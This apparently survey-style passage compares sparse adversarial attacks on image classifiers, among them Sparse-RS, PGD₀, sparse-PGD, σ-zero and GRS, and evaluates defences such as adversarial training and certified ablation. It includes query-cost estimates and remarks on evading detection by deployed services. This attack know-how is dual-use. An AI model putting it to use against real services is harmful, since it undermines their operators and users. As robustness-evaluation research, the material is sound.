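A targeted attack is harder in this setting, because the target class may initially rank too low to appear in the output. Suya and colleagues tested this with attacks that change the whole image slightly, adapting Square Attack to use only the top class and its score and to start from an image of the target class. With up to 100,000 queries, it beat the one existing attack for this setting but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. More information can't make the best possible attack worse, so the result reflects how little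 work had gone into using partial scores. Sparse attacks may behave differently, but they face the same limit on which scores are returned.

Query counts can also mislead when one attack gets help that another doesn't. ODS-RGF, which uses substitute models to guide its queries, needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitutes. They first attacked the substitutes with gradients, then ran Square Attack only on images where the result didn't fool the target model. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100% against 97.7% for ODS-RGF. The original difference in query counts therefore came mainly from the substitutes. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues avoided one such mismatch by comparing the query counts of label-only attacks only with those of other label-only attacks.

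Suya and colleagues also recommend reporting the attacker's own computing time. In their label-only tests, an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the classifier to choose each query, did best when queries were scarce. RayS, a simpler search, did better when they measured time. Easy tests can hide such differences. Square Attack fooled the classifier on about 35% of images with its first query, before receiving any feedback, so its success on those images doesn't measure how well it searches. The survey therefore recommends targeted attacks and adversarially trained models as harder tests.

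### Laboratory budgets and deployed services

In a laboratory, a query takes a fraction of a second of computing time. A deployed service may charge for each call, limit how many calls a customer can make, or withhold its scores. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per call, Sparse-RS would cost an average of $1.19 per image in the ten-seed ResNet test, and a full CornerSearch run $601.

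A service may also watch for long runs of nearly identical inputs, which sparse searches produce. When Sparse-RS swaps one pixel at a time, each candidate differs from the current image in at most two pixels out of 50,176. The number of queries an attack needs in the laboratory doesn't measure how many it could make before the service detected it.

A median of 25 queries is evidence that a classifier is fragile, but it doesn't predict how often someone will successfully attack a product built on it. Some attackers can't query their target at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who has to get past a victim's detector without having access to it. Others can make practically unlimited queries because the model runs on their own hardware in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights but still lets them query the model. A laboratory budget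 of 10,000 queries is therefore too high for the malware author and too low for the owner of the hardware.

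## Random search against attacks that use gradients

Anyone with a model's weights can also run Sparse-RS or any other black-box attack, since they can still send the model images and read its scores. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best black-box one. Yet Sparse-RS beat nearly every gradient attack that Croce and colleagues compared it with, so the gradient attacks of the time must have searched badly. Researchers have since built better ones.

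### Sparse-RS against earlier gradient attacks

The table gives the robust error of untargeted attacks on ImageNet that could change 50 pixels.

| Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | White-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA, estimated gradient | Black-box | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| PGD₀ | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD₀, estimated gradient | Black-box | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| CornerSearch (100 images) | Black-box | 82.0% | 72.0% |
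| Sparse-RS | Black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |

PGD₀, the strongest gradient attack here, was still unable to break 13.0% of the images on VGG, compared with 1.8% for Sparse-RS. Croce and Hein built it by adapting ordinary projected gradient descent to a pixel budget. With L for the loss, η for the step size and P for the projection that keeps only the best k pixels, one step is

$$x'\leftarrow P\!\left(x'+\eta\,\frac{\nabla L(x')}{\|\nabla L(x')\|_1}\right)$$

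Each step divides the gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, so the sizes of the changes add up to η before the projection. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues set η to 0.05 times the number of channel values, so a value changes by 5% of its range on average, and by much more where the gradient is large.

Surprisingly, the black-box version of JSMA, which estimates gradients, beat the white-box version, which uses exact ones. The white-box version recolours the pixel with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats until it has changed 50 pixels, so it builds only one set. The black-box version picks a new set of 50 after every ten queries, which gives it up to 1,000 chances.

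JSMA and PGD₀ were the only gradient attacks in the pixel-space comparison. In feature space, Croce and colleagues tested seven, though some were poorly suited to the task. SAPF, for example, normally changes at least 30,000 channel values, but here it could change only 50. The strongest of the seven was PDPGD, which alternates gradient steps with a step that shrinks small changes to zero. It reached a robust error of 89.6% on VGG and 87.2% on ResNet, compared with 92.8% and 88.8% for Sparse-RS. The difference on ResNet was eight images out of 500. PDPGD also has a pixel-space version, but the software library Croce and colleagues used didn't include it, so the pixel-space comparison lacks what may have been the strongest competitor to Sparse-RS.

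In targeted attacks limited to 150 features, PDPGD succeeded more often than Sparse-RS. Its success rates were 94.2% for ResNet and 92.8% for VGG, compared with 80.0% and 90.8% for Sparse-RS. With a limit of 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on 95.6% of images for ResNet and PGD₀ on 67.8%. The feature limit is much tighter, since 150 pixels contain 450 channel values.

### Sparse-PGD: a score and a colour for every pixel

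Zhong and Liu designed sparse-PGD so that, unlike in PGD₀, a pixel can build up its case over several steps. For each pixel i, the attack stores a colour change rᵢ and a score. The mask u is 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and 0 for the rest, which gives the image

$$x'=x+u\,r$$

The attack computes the gradient of the loss at this image and uses it twice. It moves the stored colours by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as ordinary PGD does. It also raises or lowers the score of each pixel according to

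$$\langle\nabla_i L,\,r_i\rangle$$

This is a gradient-based estimate of how much the loss would rise if the pixel took its stored colour. Another factor slows the changes when a score becomes extreme.

One version, called "projected", adjusts the colours of only the k pixels in the mask, so a pixel outside it keeps its previous colour, which may be random. The other, called "unprojected", adjusts the stored colours of all the pixels, so a pixel newly added to the mask already has a colour chosen using the gradient. The published formula gives pixels with higher scores more weight in this update, but the weights have no effect because they are always positive and the update uses only the sign of the gradient.

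With 20 pixels, both versions and Sparse-RS broke every image on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so Zhong and Liu had to use adversarially trained networks to tell them apart. The result depended on the training:

| Networks trained to resist | Number | Robust accuracy, Sparse-RS | Robust accuracy, sparse-PGD (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change to every channel (L∞) | 4 | 6.1–8.5% | 9.0–9.9% |
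| A change of limited L2 size | 4 | 10.5–18.8% | 6.3–15.8% |
| A change of limited L1 size | 2 | 24.6–25.0% | 17.9–18.1% |

Sparse-RS was ahead on all four L∞ networks and behind on the other six. Zhong and Liu attribute its lead to gradient masking, which they say is common in sparse attacks because projection often turns an update away from the gradient's direction.

Larger images and larger budgets favour sparse-PGD. On traffic-sign images resized to 224 by 224, with a budget of 600 pixels, an ordinary classifier was correct on 18.0% of images after Sparse-RS and 0.3% after sparse-PGD. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a similar pattern on 1,000 ImageNet images. The next table shows robust accuracy after each attack, using the better version of sparse-PGD. All the networks except the first had L∞ training, and XCiT is a transformer.

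| Network | k = 20, Sparse-RS | k = 20, sparse-PGD | k = 50, Sparse-RS | k = 50, sparse-PGD | k = 100, Sparse-RS | k = 100, sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 20.0% | 23.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 12.7% | 14.4% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 19.8% | 27.2% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 17.9% | 21.4% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
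| XCiT-S12 | 51.2% | 48.0% | 40.3% | 30.5% | 34.0% | 15.8% |

With a budget of 20 pixels, Sparse-RS was the stronger attack on four of the five networks. It was stronger on two with 50 pixels and on none with 100. The gap was largest on XCiT, where doubling the budget from 50 to 100 pixels nearly halved the number of images that survived sparse-PGD, but Sparse-RS gained only six points. Zhong and Liu suggest that a small k helps random search because there are fewer combinations to explore. A search that has to choose 100 pixels also needs more successful swaps, and it had the same 10,000 queries to find them.

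### Sigma-zero and GreedyPixel

Sparse-PGD needs a fixed k. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead use gradients to look for the smallest number of changed features. An exact count is useless to a gradient method, because it stays the same when a change shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 and then jumps when the change reaches zero. They replace it with a smooth approximation. For changes δᵢ to the individual channel values,

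$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta)=\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a changed feature, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack minimises the sum of these counts, divided by the number of features, plus a loss that is zero when the model is wrong and at least one when it is right. It therefore mainly tries to fool the model until it succeeds, then mainly removes changes until the model is right again, and repeats this cycle.

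The smooth count leaves many tiny changes, so after each step the attack also resets every change below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model misclassifies the image and falls while the model classifies it correctly. The first step moves the value with the largest gradient by up to its full range and the others in proportion. The attack therefore immediately resets any value whose gradient is less than 30% of the largest. The steps shrink over time, and the attack returns the successful image with the fewest changed features.

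In the tests from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, σ-zero beat Sparse-RS by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on four of the five ImageNet networks at k = 50. One of the four was XCiT, where σ-zero left 37.2% of images unbroken. On the fifth network, the standard ResNet-50, it left 5.7% unbroken, slightly more than the 5.3% for Sparse-RS. σ-zero did far worse than Sparse-RS on CIFAR-10, where it left 26.7% of images unbroken with five pixels on a standard network, compared with 6.8% for Sparse-RS.

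These comparisons put σ-zero at a disadvantage because it minimises the number of changed features, while the tests counted changed pixels. By σ-zero's measure, changing one channel in each of 25 pixels (25 features) is better than changing all three channels in ten pixels (30 features). With a limit of 20 pixels, only the ten-pixel change counts as a success.

GreedyPixel, which sets pixels one at a time in a fixed order, also did poorly in these tests. The tests ordered pixels by the target model's gradients on the original image and let the attack change only the first k. GreedyPixel failed on 61.1% of images on the standard CIFAR-10 network at k = 5, and on 19.0% to 58.6% on the ImageNet networks at k = 50. A fixed order works poorly for a sparse attack if the gradients rank the pixels badly. In its normal use, GreedyPixel makes small changes to many pixels and depends less on the first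 few in the order.

PGD₀'s results can depend heavily on its settings. In the newer test, it left 48.2% of images unbroken on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 50 pixels. In Croce and colleagues' earlier test, with the same budget and architecture, it left only 18.8%. The tests used different images, but they also used different step sizes, about 471 in the newer test and 7,526 in the older one. Smaller steps seriously weaken PGD₀ because a pixel outside the chosen set has to change enough in a single step to enter it. The newer figures therefore probably understate the attack's strength.

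### Why blind swaps can beat gradients

In the local-search terms of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose candidates and accepts all of them, whereas Sparse-RS proposes candidates at random and accepts only improvements. Sparse-PGD therefore depends much more on the gradient being right.

The bound on the gradient's error for a single pixel comes from following the pixel as it moves from its current colour to the new one. Let v be the full change. The gradient is exact at the start, but after a fraction t of the way it may have drifted by up to λt‖v‖, where λ limits how fast it can vary. Adding up the resulting error along the path gives

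$$\int_0^1 \lambda t\,\|v\|^2\,dt=\frac{\lambda\|v\|^2}{2}\le\frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

since each of the C channels can change by at most 1. The gradient is sure to be right that a new pixel will help only if the predicted gain exceeds this limit.

Error in the gradient's prediction matters much less for an ordinary attack that may change each channel by up to 8/255. Its changes are about 32 times smaller than a full-range change, so the predicted effect of changing a pixel is also about 32 times smaller. But the possible error shrinks with the square of the change, so it is about 1,000 times smaller. Relative to the predicted effect, the error can therefore be about 32 times larger in a sparse attack.

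Nobody knows λ for a real network, and standard networks are only piecewise smooth, so the researchers measured the errors directly. They stopped searches before steps 100 and 1,000, tried changes to single pixels and compared the true effects of those changes with the predicted ones. The table shows the results from the stop before step 1,000. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values.

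| What the gradient predicts | Measure | Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | Five ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of adding a pixel | Correlation | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.21 to 0.04 |
| The order of the pixels to add | Rank correlation | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| The order of the pixels to remove | Rank correlation | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.43 to 0.65 |
| The best corner colour for a new pixel | Right answers (chance 12.5%) | 26–36% | 15–23% |

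The gradient can be most misleading for the pixels it ranks highest. On two robust ImageNet networks, it predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding one raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was −0.09.

Gradients were a better guide to which of the changed pixels to remove. On CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS on the five networks where the rank correlation for removals was at least 0.36 and lost on the seven where it was at most 0.25. This pattern didn't hold on ImageNet, where Sparse-RS won with 50 pixels on both ResNet-50s with L∞ training, even though the correlation was 0.64 or 0.65.

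### Three hundred steps or 70 million

If the gradient reveals nothing about which pixels help, everything depends on the acceptance rule. Take the earlier example of an image with 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and an attack that changes 20 and needs ten helpful ones. Suppose it already has five. A random swap replaces a useless pixel with a helpful one with a probability of

$$\frac{15}{20}\times\frac{45}{1004}\approx 3.4\%$$

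and does the reverse with a probability of

$$\frac{5}{20}\times\frac{959}{1004}\approx 23.9\%$$

A search that accepts every swap loses a helpful pixel seven times as often as it gains one, so it drifts back towards the average for a random set, about one helpful pixel in 20. If the search keeps only improvements, it takes about 30 steps on average to add a sixth helpful pixel and never loses it. The average wait rises from 20 steps for the first helpful pixel to about 45 for the tenth, and the ten waits add up to about 300 steps.

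For blind moves that the search always accepts, the chance that any one set of 20 succeeds is at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10}\approx 1.4\times10^{-8}$$

or one in about 70 million. The first factor counts the ways to choose ten of the 20 changed pixels, and the second is an upper limit on the chance that all ten are helpful. The exact chance is lower still, about one in 250 million.

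Real gradients usually carry some information, so sparse-PGD has a much better chance of success than in this example. But the example shows how Sparse-RS can outperform it without information about which pixels would help. Sparse-RS only needs to check whether a change is an improvement, which it can do with the classifier's scores.

### GRS: the gradient proposes and the loss decides

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), is a version of Sparse-RS that uses gradients to choose its swaps. It starts with k random pixels in random colours and repeats these steps:

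1. Use the gradient at the current image to predict how much each outside pixel would help in its best corner colour, and how much each changed pixel is contributing.
2. Draw the pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for high predicted gains.
3. Draw the same number of pixels to remove, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
4. Give each new pixel the corner colour indicated by the signs of the gradient.
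5. Test the new image. If the margin is lower, keep it and use its gradient from then on. If not, go back, and don't propose the same pixels again until the next success.

The attack swaps fewer pixels over time, as Sparse-RS does. If too few pixels are left to propose, it clears its list of excluded pixels.

A "temperature" T controls how strongly the draws follow the predictions. If z is a pixel's predicted value in standard deviations above the average, the chance of drawing it is proportional to

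$$e^{z/T}$$

GRS uses T = 4 for additions, so a pixel four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At T = 1, which GRS uses for removals, it would be 55 times as likely. On the robust ImageNet ResNets, a few pixels have such extreme predictions that even at T = 2 the search would effectively choose additions from one to three pixels out of 50,126, and the predictions for those pixels are the least reliable.

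The next table shows robust accuracy on some of the networks tested. It includes sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), an ensemble that runs both versions of sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS.

| Network | k | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, better version | σ-zero | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 6.8% | 8.7% | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training (Gowal) | 20 | 7.2% | 9.4% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
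| CIFAR-10, L2 training (Sehwag) | 20 | 10.9% | 5.8% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Wong) | 50 | 9.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 50 | 40.3% | 30.5% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was stronger than the whole ensemble or within one point of it on 17 of the 18 main settings, and significantly stronger on eight. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with L2 training in the table, where GRS was 1.7 points behind. GRS was never weaker than Sparse-RS on the main settings, although Sparse-RS was half a point ahead on one ResNet-50 with only 20 pixels.

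GRS also misses some adversarial examples. On XCiT, combining its successes with those of sAA lowers robust accuracy to 23.4%, three percentage points below the result for GRS alone.

The researchers chose the settings on separate images, which guards against tuning the attack to the test set. They selected three of the features after comparing nine variants on two ImageNet networks, but those features also helped on the other three networks. The paper is a recent preprint, and its code wasn't public when the paper appeared, so other researchers have yet to confirm the results.

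### Removing one part at a time

The acceptance rule mattered far more than the gradient. Making GRS accept every candidate raised robust accuracy after the attack by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 settings and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. On the standard ResNet-50, for example, it rose from 3.3% to 27.3%.

Removing the gradient altogether weakened the attack much less. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with an earlier version of GRS that performed equally well there. Without the gradient, it failed on 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points more of the images. Choosing colours at random instead of by the gradient accounted for 0.9 to 2.5 points, and drawing pixels uniformly for 0.5 to 1.3.

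Following the gradient too closely can make the attack worse. On the images used to choose the settings, GRS left 7.4% and 7.8% unbroken on the two ImageNet networks. Lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1, which makes GRS follow the gradient more closely, raised these figures to 13.0% and 11.0%. Both are higher than the 11.0% and 10.8% left by Sparse-RS, which chooses its pixels without using the gradient.

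The rule against proposing a pixel twice made little difference on most CIFAR-10 networks. On the three robust ImageNet ResNets, removing it made the attack 1.1 to 2.0 points worse, probably because the search kept returning to the few pixels with extreme predictions.

### Comparing the costs

An iteration of a gradient attack takes more computation than a query because it needs a backward pass to compute the gradient as well as a forward pass to compute the scores. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so one iteration is equivalent to three queries. Cinà and colleagues count a backward pass as one forward pass, so they gave Sparse-RS two queries for each step of σ-zero. The table converts the main comparisons using three queries per iteration.

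| Comparison | Iterations of the gradient attack | Equivalent forward passes | Queries for Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ (Croce and colleagues) | 2,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| PDPGD, untargeted (Croce and colleagues) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| PDPGD, targeted (Croce and colleagues) | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| σ-zero (Cinà and colleagues) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Sparse-PGD (Zhong and Liu) | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
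| GRS (*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*) | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

Sparse-RS was allowed more computation than the gradient attacks in the comparisons that it mostly won, and less in later ones. PDPGD's win in targeted attacks is more impressive because it used less than a third of the computation that Sparse-RS did. The gradient attacks' later wins are harder to judge. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 queries, so 30,000 might remove some of its deficit, but the GRS paper doesn't report a run that long. It compares GRS's computation with that of sAA, which uses up to 70,000 forward passes per image. With almost as many passes, the earlier version of GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in eight of 13 CIFAR-10 settings and significantly weaker in one.

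GRS may also need less computation than stated. The published algorithm computes a gradient for every candidate but uses it only if the candidate is accepted, so an implementation could skip the backward pass after each rejection. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks, the predicted acceptance rate for single swaps was around 2% by step 1,000, so most steps at that stage would take little more computation than a query.

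The ranking by running time is different. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, the projected version of sparse-PGD took 117 to 172 seconds, GRS took 138 to 166, and Sparse-RS took 277 to 423. Sparse-RS should have been the fastest based on its number of passes, and its code is probably the reason it wasn't. In Zhong and Liu's timing test, Sparse-RS took 59 minutes and projected sparse-PGD took 42, even though sparse-PGD succeeded on fewer images on that network and so ran to the end more often.

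These conversions, such as counting a white-box iteration as three queries, are useful to someone testing their own model, who can choose between forward and backward passes. They don't apply to an outside attacker using a cloud service, because its customers can't run backward passes. Attackers who have the weights face no query limit and are limited only by their own computing time.

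## Testing claims of robustness to sparse changes

To support a claim that a classifier resists sparse attacks, researchers usually report its robust accuracy under one or more attacks. Anyone can check an adversarial image that an attack finds, but a failure shows only that this attack, with these settings and this many queries, didn't find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the tested images.

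A second attack can lower this upper limit on robust accuracy but can't raise it, because an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. An upper limit also holds for larger sparsity budgets. For example, robust accuracy can't be higher at k = 24 than at k = 20, because an attacker who may change 24 pixels can choose to change just 20.

A certificate proves that no change of up to k pixels can alter the classifier's answer for a particular image, so it gives a lower limit on the number of pixels an attack must change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* cites a paper on randomised ablation, a certified defence that provides such proofs. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels blanked out at random, and returns the most common label.

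Suppose each copy of a CIFAR-10 image shows only 20 of the 1,024 pixels, and an attacker changes 20 pixels. The share of copies that show at least one changed pixel is

$$1-\binom{1004}{20}\Big/\binom{1024}{20}\approx 33\%$$

The attacker can't influence the other 67%. If the true class had 90% of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 57% and still wins. (In practice, the program estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty.)

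If certificates cover 25% of the test images and attacks leave 60% unbroken, the true robust accuracy is between 25% and 60%. It is unknown whether the 35% of images that are neither certified nor broken are robust. If an attack breaks a certified image, there is a mistake, perhaps in the proof, in the program, or in comparing a certificate that limits the number of changed features with an attack that limits the number of changed pixels.

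### The ABS models: a defence without usable gradients

Schott and colleagues built two classifiers for MNIST digits, ABS ("analysis by synthesis") and Binary ABS. Each contains ten small generative networks, one per digit, that produce images from a short code. To classify an image, the classifier tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. It then picks the digit whose network explains the image best. Binary ABS first turns every pixel fully black or white. Both classify 99.0% of unaltered digits correctly.

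A white-box attacker would have to compute gradients through this whole search, which Croce and colleagues thought would take too much computation. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of gradients might give their model an unfair advantage, so they ran many kinds of attack, including one designed for ABS, and promised to release the model for others to test. But their evidence on sparse changes came from only two label-only methods, plain salt-and-pepper noise and the Pointwise attack.

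Croce and colleagues later tested both models with two score-based attacks. The table gives the robust error at k = 12.

| Attack | Effort per image | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 10 restarts | 31% | 23% |
| CornerSearch | 50,000 queries | 29% | 28% |
| Sparse-RS | 5 runs of 10,000 queries | 55% | 51% |

Croce and colleagues used only 100 images, so the Sparse-RS figures have a margin of error of about ten points. The differences between Pointwise and CornerSearch could easily be due to chance. Sparse-RS leads Pointwise by 24 and 28 points, which is too much to be due to chance, even if the Pointwise figures also came from only 100 images.

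Croce and colleagues took the Pointwise figures from the ABS paper, but a table in that paper gives accuracies of 78% and 82%, or errors of 22% and 18%. It isn't clear why the two sets of figures differ. With the lower errors, the gap between Pointwise and Sparse-RS would be even wider.

The new results also weaken Schott and colleagues' conclusion that both ABS models were much more robust to sparse changes than the four other classifiers they tested, which kept between 0% and 38% accuracy at k = 12. Sparse-RS reduces the ABS models' accuracy to 45% and 49%, so their lead over the best of the other four is now about the size of the sampling error. Sparse-RS would probably lower the other scores too, so the ABS models may well still be the most robust, but upper limits from different attacks can't establish a ranking.

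ABS has a lower limit on the L2 size of a change that can fool it, not on the number of pixels changed. Schott and colleagues estimated that this limit averages 0.69 across images, while the median L2 size in their best attacks was 2.3. Turning one black pixel white is a change of L2 size 1, so for an image with an average limit, the guarantee doesn't rule out even a one-pixel attack.

### Networks trained for L2 and L1 robustness

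Adversarial training against one kind of change may also help against another. Croce and colleagues tested this on two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against changes of limited L2 size and the other against changes of limited L1 size. The table gives the robust error first for k = 24 pixels, then for k = 24 features. FMN is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change.

| Attack | L2-trained, pixels | L1-trained, pixels | L2-trained, features | L1-trained, features |
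|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ (white-box) | 68.7% | 72.7% | – | – |
| FMN (white-box) | – | – | 52.9% | 28.2% |
| PDPGD (white-box) | – | – | 46.4% | 26.9% |
| CornerSearch | 59.3% | 64.9% | 43.2% | 29.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 85.7% | 81.0% | 63.4% | 38.3% |

In pixel space, the L2-trained network looks more robust than the L1-trained one under PGD₀ and CornerSearch, but less robust under Sparse-RS. A researcher who used only PGD₀ would have overstated the robust accuracy of both networks and probably recommended the wrong one.

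Whether k counts pixels or features matters even more than the choice of attack. Against Sparse-RS with "k = 24", the L1-trained network has a robust accuracy of 19.0% if k counts pixels and 61.7% if it counts features. The sizes of the changes help explain this gap. A random corner colour moves each channel by half its range on average, so changing 24 features has an average L1 size of 12. Zhong and Liu give 12 as the training limit for a network of the same design and training method, so these changes are about as large as those used in training. Changing 24 pixels changes 72 features, so the average L1 size is 36.

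L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually covers only changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Changing one channel of one pixel by its full range is twice that, so it isn't surprising that the L2-trained network did worse in feature space.

Sparse-RS didn't find every adversarial image either. At k = 24 pixels, Sparse-RS alone left a robust accuracy of 19.0%. Zhong and Liu attacked what appears to be the same L1-trained network with the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which left 16.9% with only 20 pixels. If the network is the same, its robust accuracy at k = 24 can't be much above 16.9%.

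### Testing with the attack used in training

Zhong and Liu also used their gradient attack, sparse-PGD, for adversarial training. They call the basic version sAT. The other version, sTRADES, uses the TRADES training method, which balances accuracy on ordinary images against stable predictions under attack. Both versions run sparse-PGD for 20 iterations on every batch of training images and let it change up to 120 pixels per image, six times as many as in the tests.

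For comparison, they trained two networks against the older gradient attack PGD₀. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images at k = 20. For sAT and sTRADES, "training attack" means the more effective of the two versions of sparse-PGD.

| Network | No attack | Training attack | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀, basic training | 77.5% | 56.0% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀, TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
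| sAT | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

All four networks look robust against the attack used to train them. The two trained with PGD₀ have almost no robustness to Sparse-RS. The other two keep a good part of their robustness, but they are much less robust to Sparse-RS than to sparse-PGD. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found the same pattern on 2,000 test images. On sAT and sTRADES, the two versions of sparse-PGD left 75.0% to 84.0% of images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 35.2% and 61.4%.

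The probable cause is gradient masking. During training, the loss on attacked images falls if the network becomes harder to fool or if its gradients start to lead sparse-PGD towards harmless pixels. A test with the same attack can't distinguish these outcomes. Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

Measurements on the two networks fit this explanation. The correlation between the effect of adding a pixel predicted from the gradients and the actual effect was −0.29 on sAT and −0.13 on sTRADES, so pixels predicted to help the attack more tended to help it less. Choosing among the eight corner colours by gradient gave the right colour 13% of the time on sAT and 11% on sTRADES, about as often as a random guess. Removing pixels by gradient ranking harmed the attack more than removing them at random, by 36% on sAT and 52% on sTRADES.

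Strangely, the gradient-guided attack GRS still broke 3.4 percentage points more of the sTRADES images than Sparse-RS did. The paper does not explain why. The acceptance rule in GRS limits the damage from bad predictions, but Sparse-RS has the same rule, so it does not explain why GRS did better.

Changing k can reveal masking without a detailed study of the gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on sAT. The row for k = 20 comes from 2,000 images and the others from 1,000.

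| k | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Against the sAT network, sparse-PGD barely improves when it can change six times as many pixels, though that should help an attacker a great deal. On a network with L∞ training, the same increase reduced robust accuracy after projected sparse-PGD from 52.8% to 1.3%. A nearly flat curve is a reason to suspect that the attack is weak. The last row also shows that training with 120 changed pixels doesn't make a network robust to that many, since its robust accuracy on these images is at most 19.5%.

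The most extreme case comes from attempts to reduce the computation needed for training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* reduced sparse-PGD to a single step during training. One of the resulting networks classified 77.5% of unaltered test images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, so the attack made the images easier to classify. Against sAA, the network's robust accuracy was 0.0%.

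The researchers also scaled the one-step changes down, in case they were too large. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the main problem was that the attack chose the wrong pixels, not the size of the changes. Their own method, Fast-LS-ℓ₀, uses softened labels and a loss similar to the one in TRADES to make one-step training more stable. They report that it greatly narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

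### What sparse-AutoAttack adds

Zhong and Liu built sAA so that a test wouldn't depend on only one kind of attack. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD, then projected sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, with 10,000 iterations each. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the later ones skip it. All three attacks are untargeted in the version for scattered pixels.

The next table shows robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 networks from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. In the last column, an image counts as broken if either sAA or GRS breaks it.

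| Network | k | Sparse-RS alone | Both versions of sparse-PGD | sAA | sAA and GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| L∞ training (Wang) | 20 | 5.8% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| L2 training (Rade) | 20 | 13.3% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| sAT | 20 | 35.2% | 73.6% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 61.4% | 80.3% | 61.3% | 56.3% |

Adding Sparse-RS to the two gradient attacks lowers robust accuracy by 38.4 points on sAT and 19.0 on sTRADES. On the nine public networks with L∞ or L2 training, it lowers it by only 0.1 to 3.5 points. A gradient-free attack is therefore most useful when the gradients are misleading, and a tester may not know in advance whether they are.

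Even sAA gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. On sTRADES, GRS broke another 5.0% of the images, so Zhong and Liu's published figure of 61.7% is probably several points too high, although it comes from the whole test set rather than these 2,000 images.

Among the networks in Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 comparison, sTRADES is still clearly the most robust to sparse changes. At k = 20, robust accuracy under sAA is 5.3% to 6.7% for the four networks with L∞ training, 4.9% to 14.1% for the four with L2 training and about 17% for the two with L1 training. Adversarial training against sparse-PGD gave sAT and sTRADES real robustness as well as misleading gradients.

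The ensemble takes the most computation on robust networks, because only images that withstand all three attacks need the full 70,000 forward passes. On sTRADES, these images make up 61.7% of the test set and need about 430 million passes in total.

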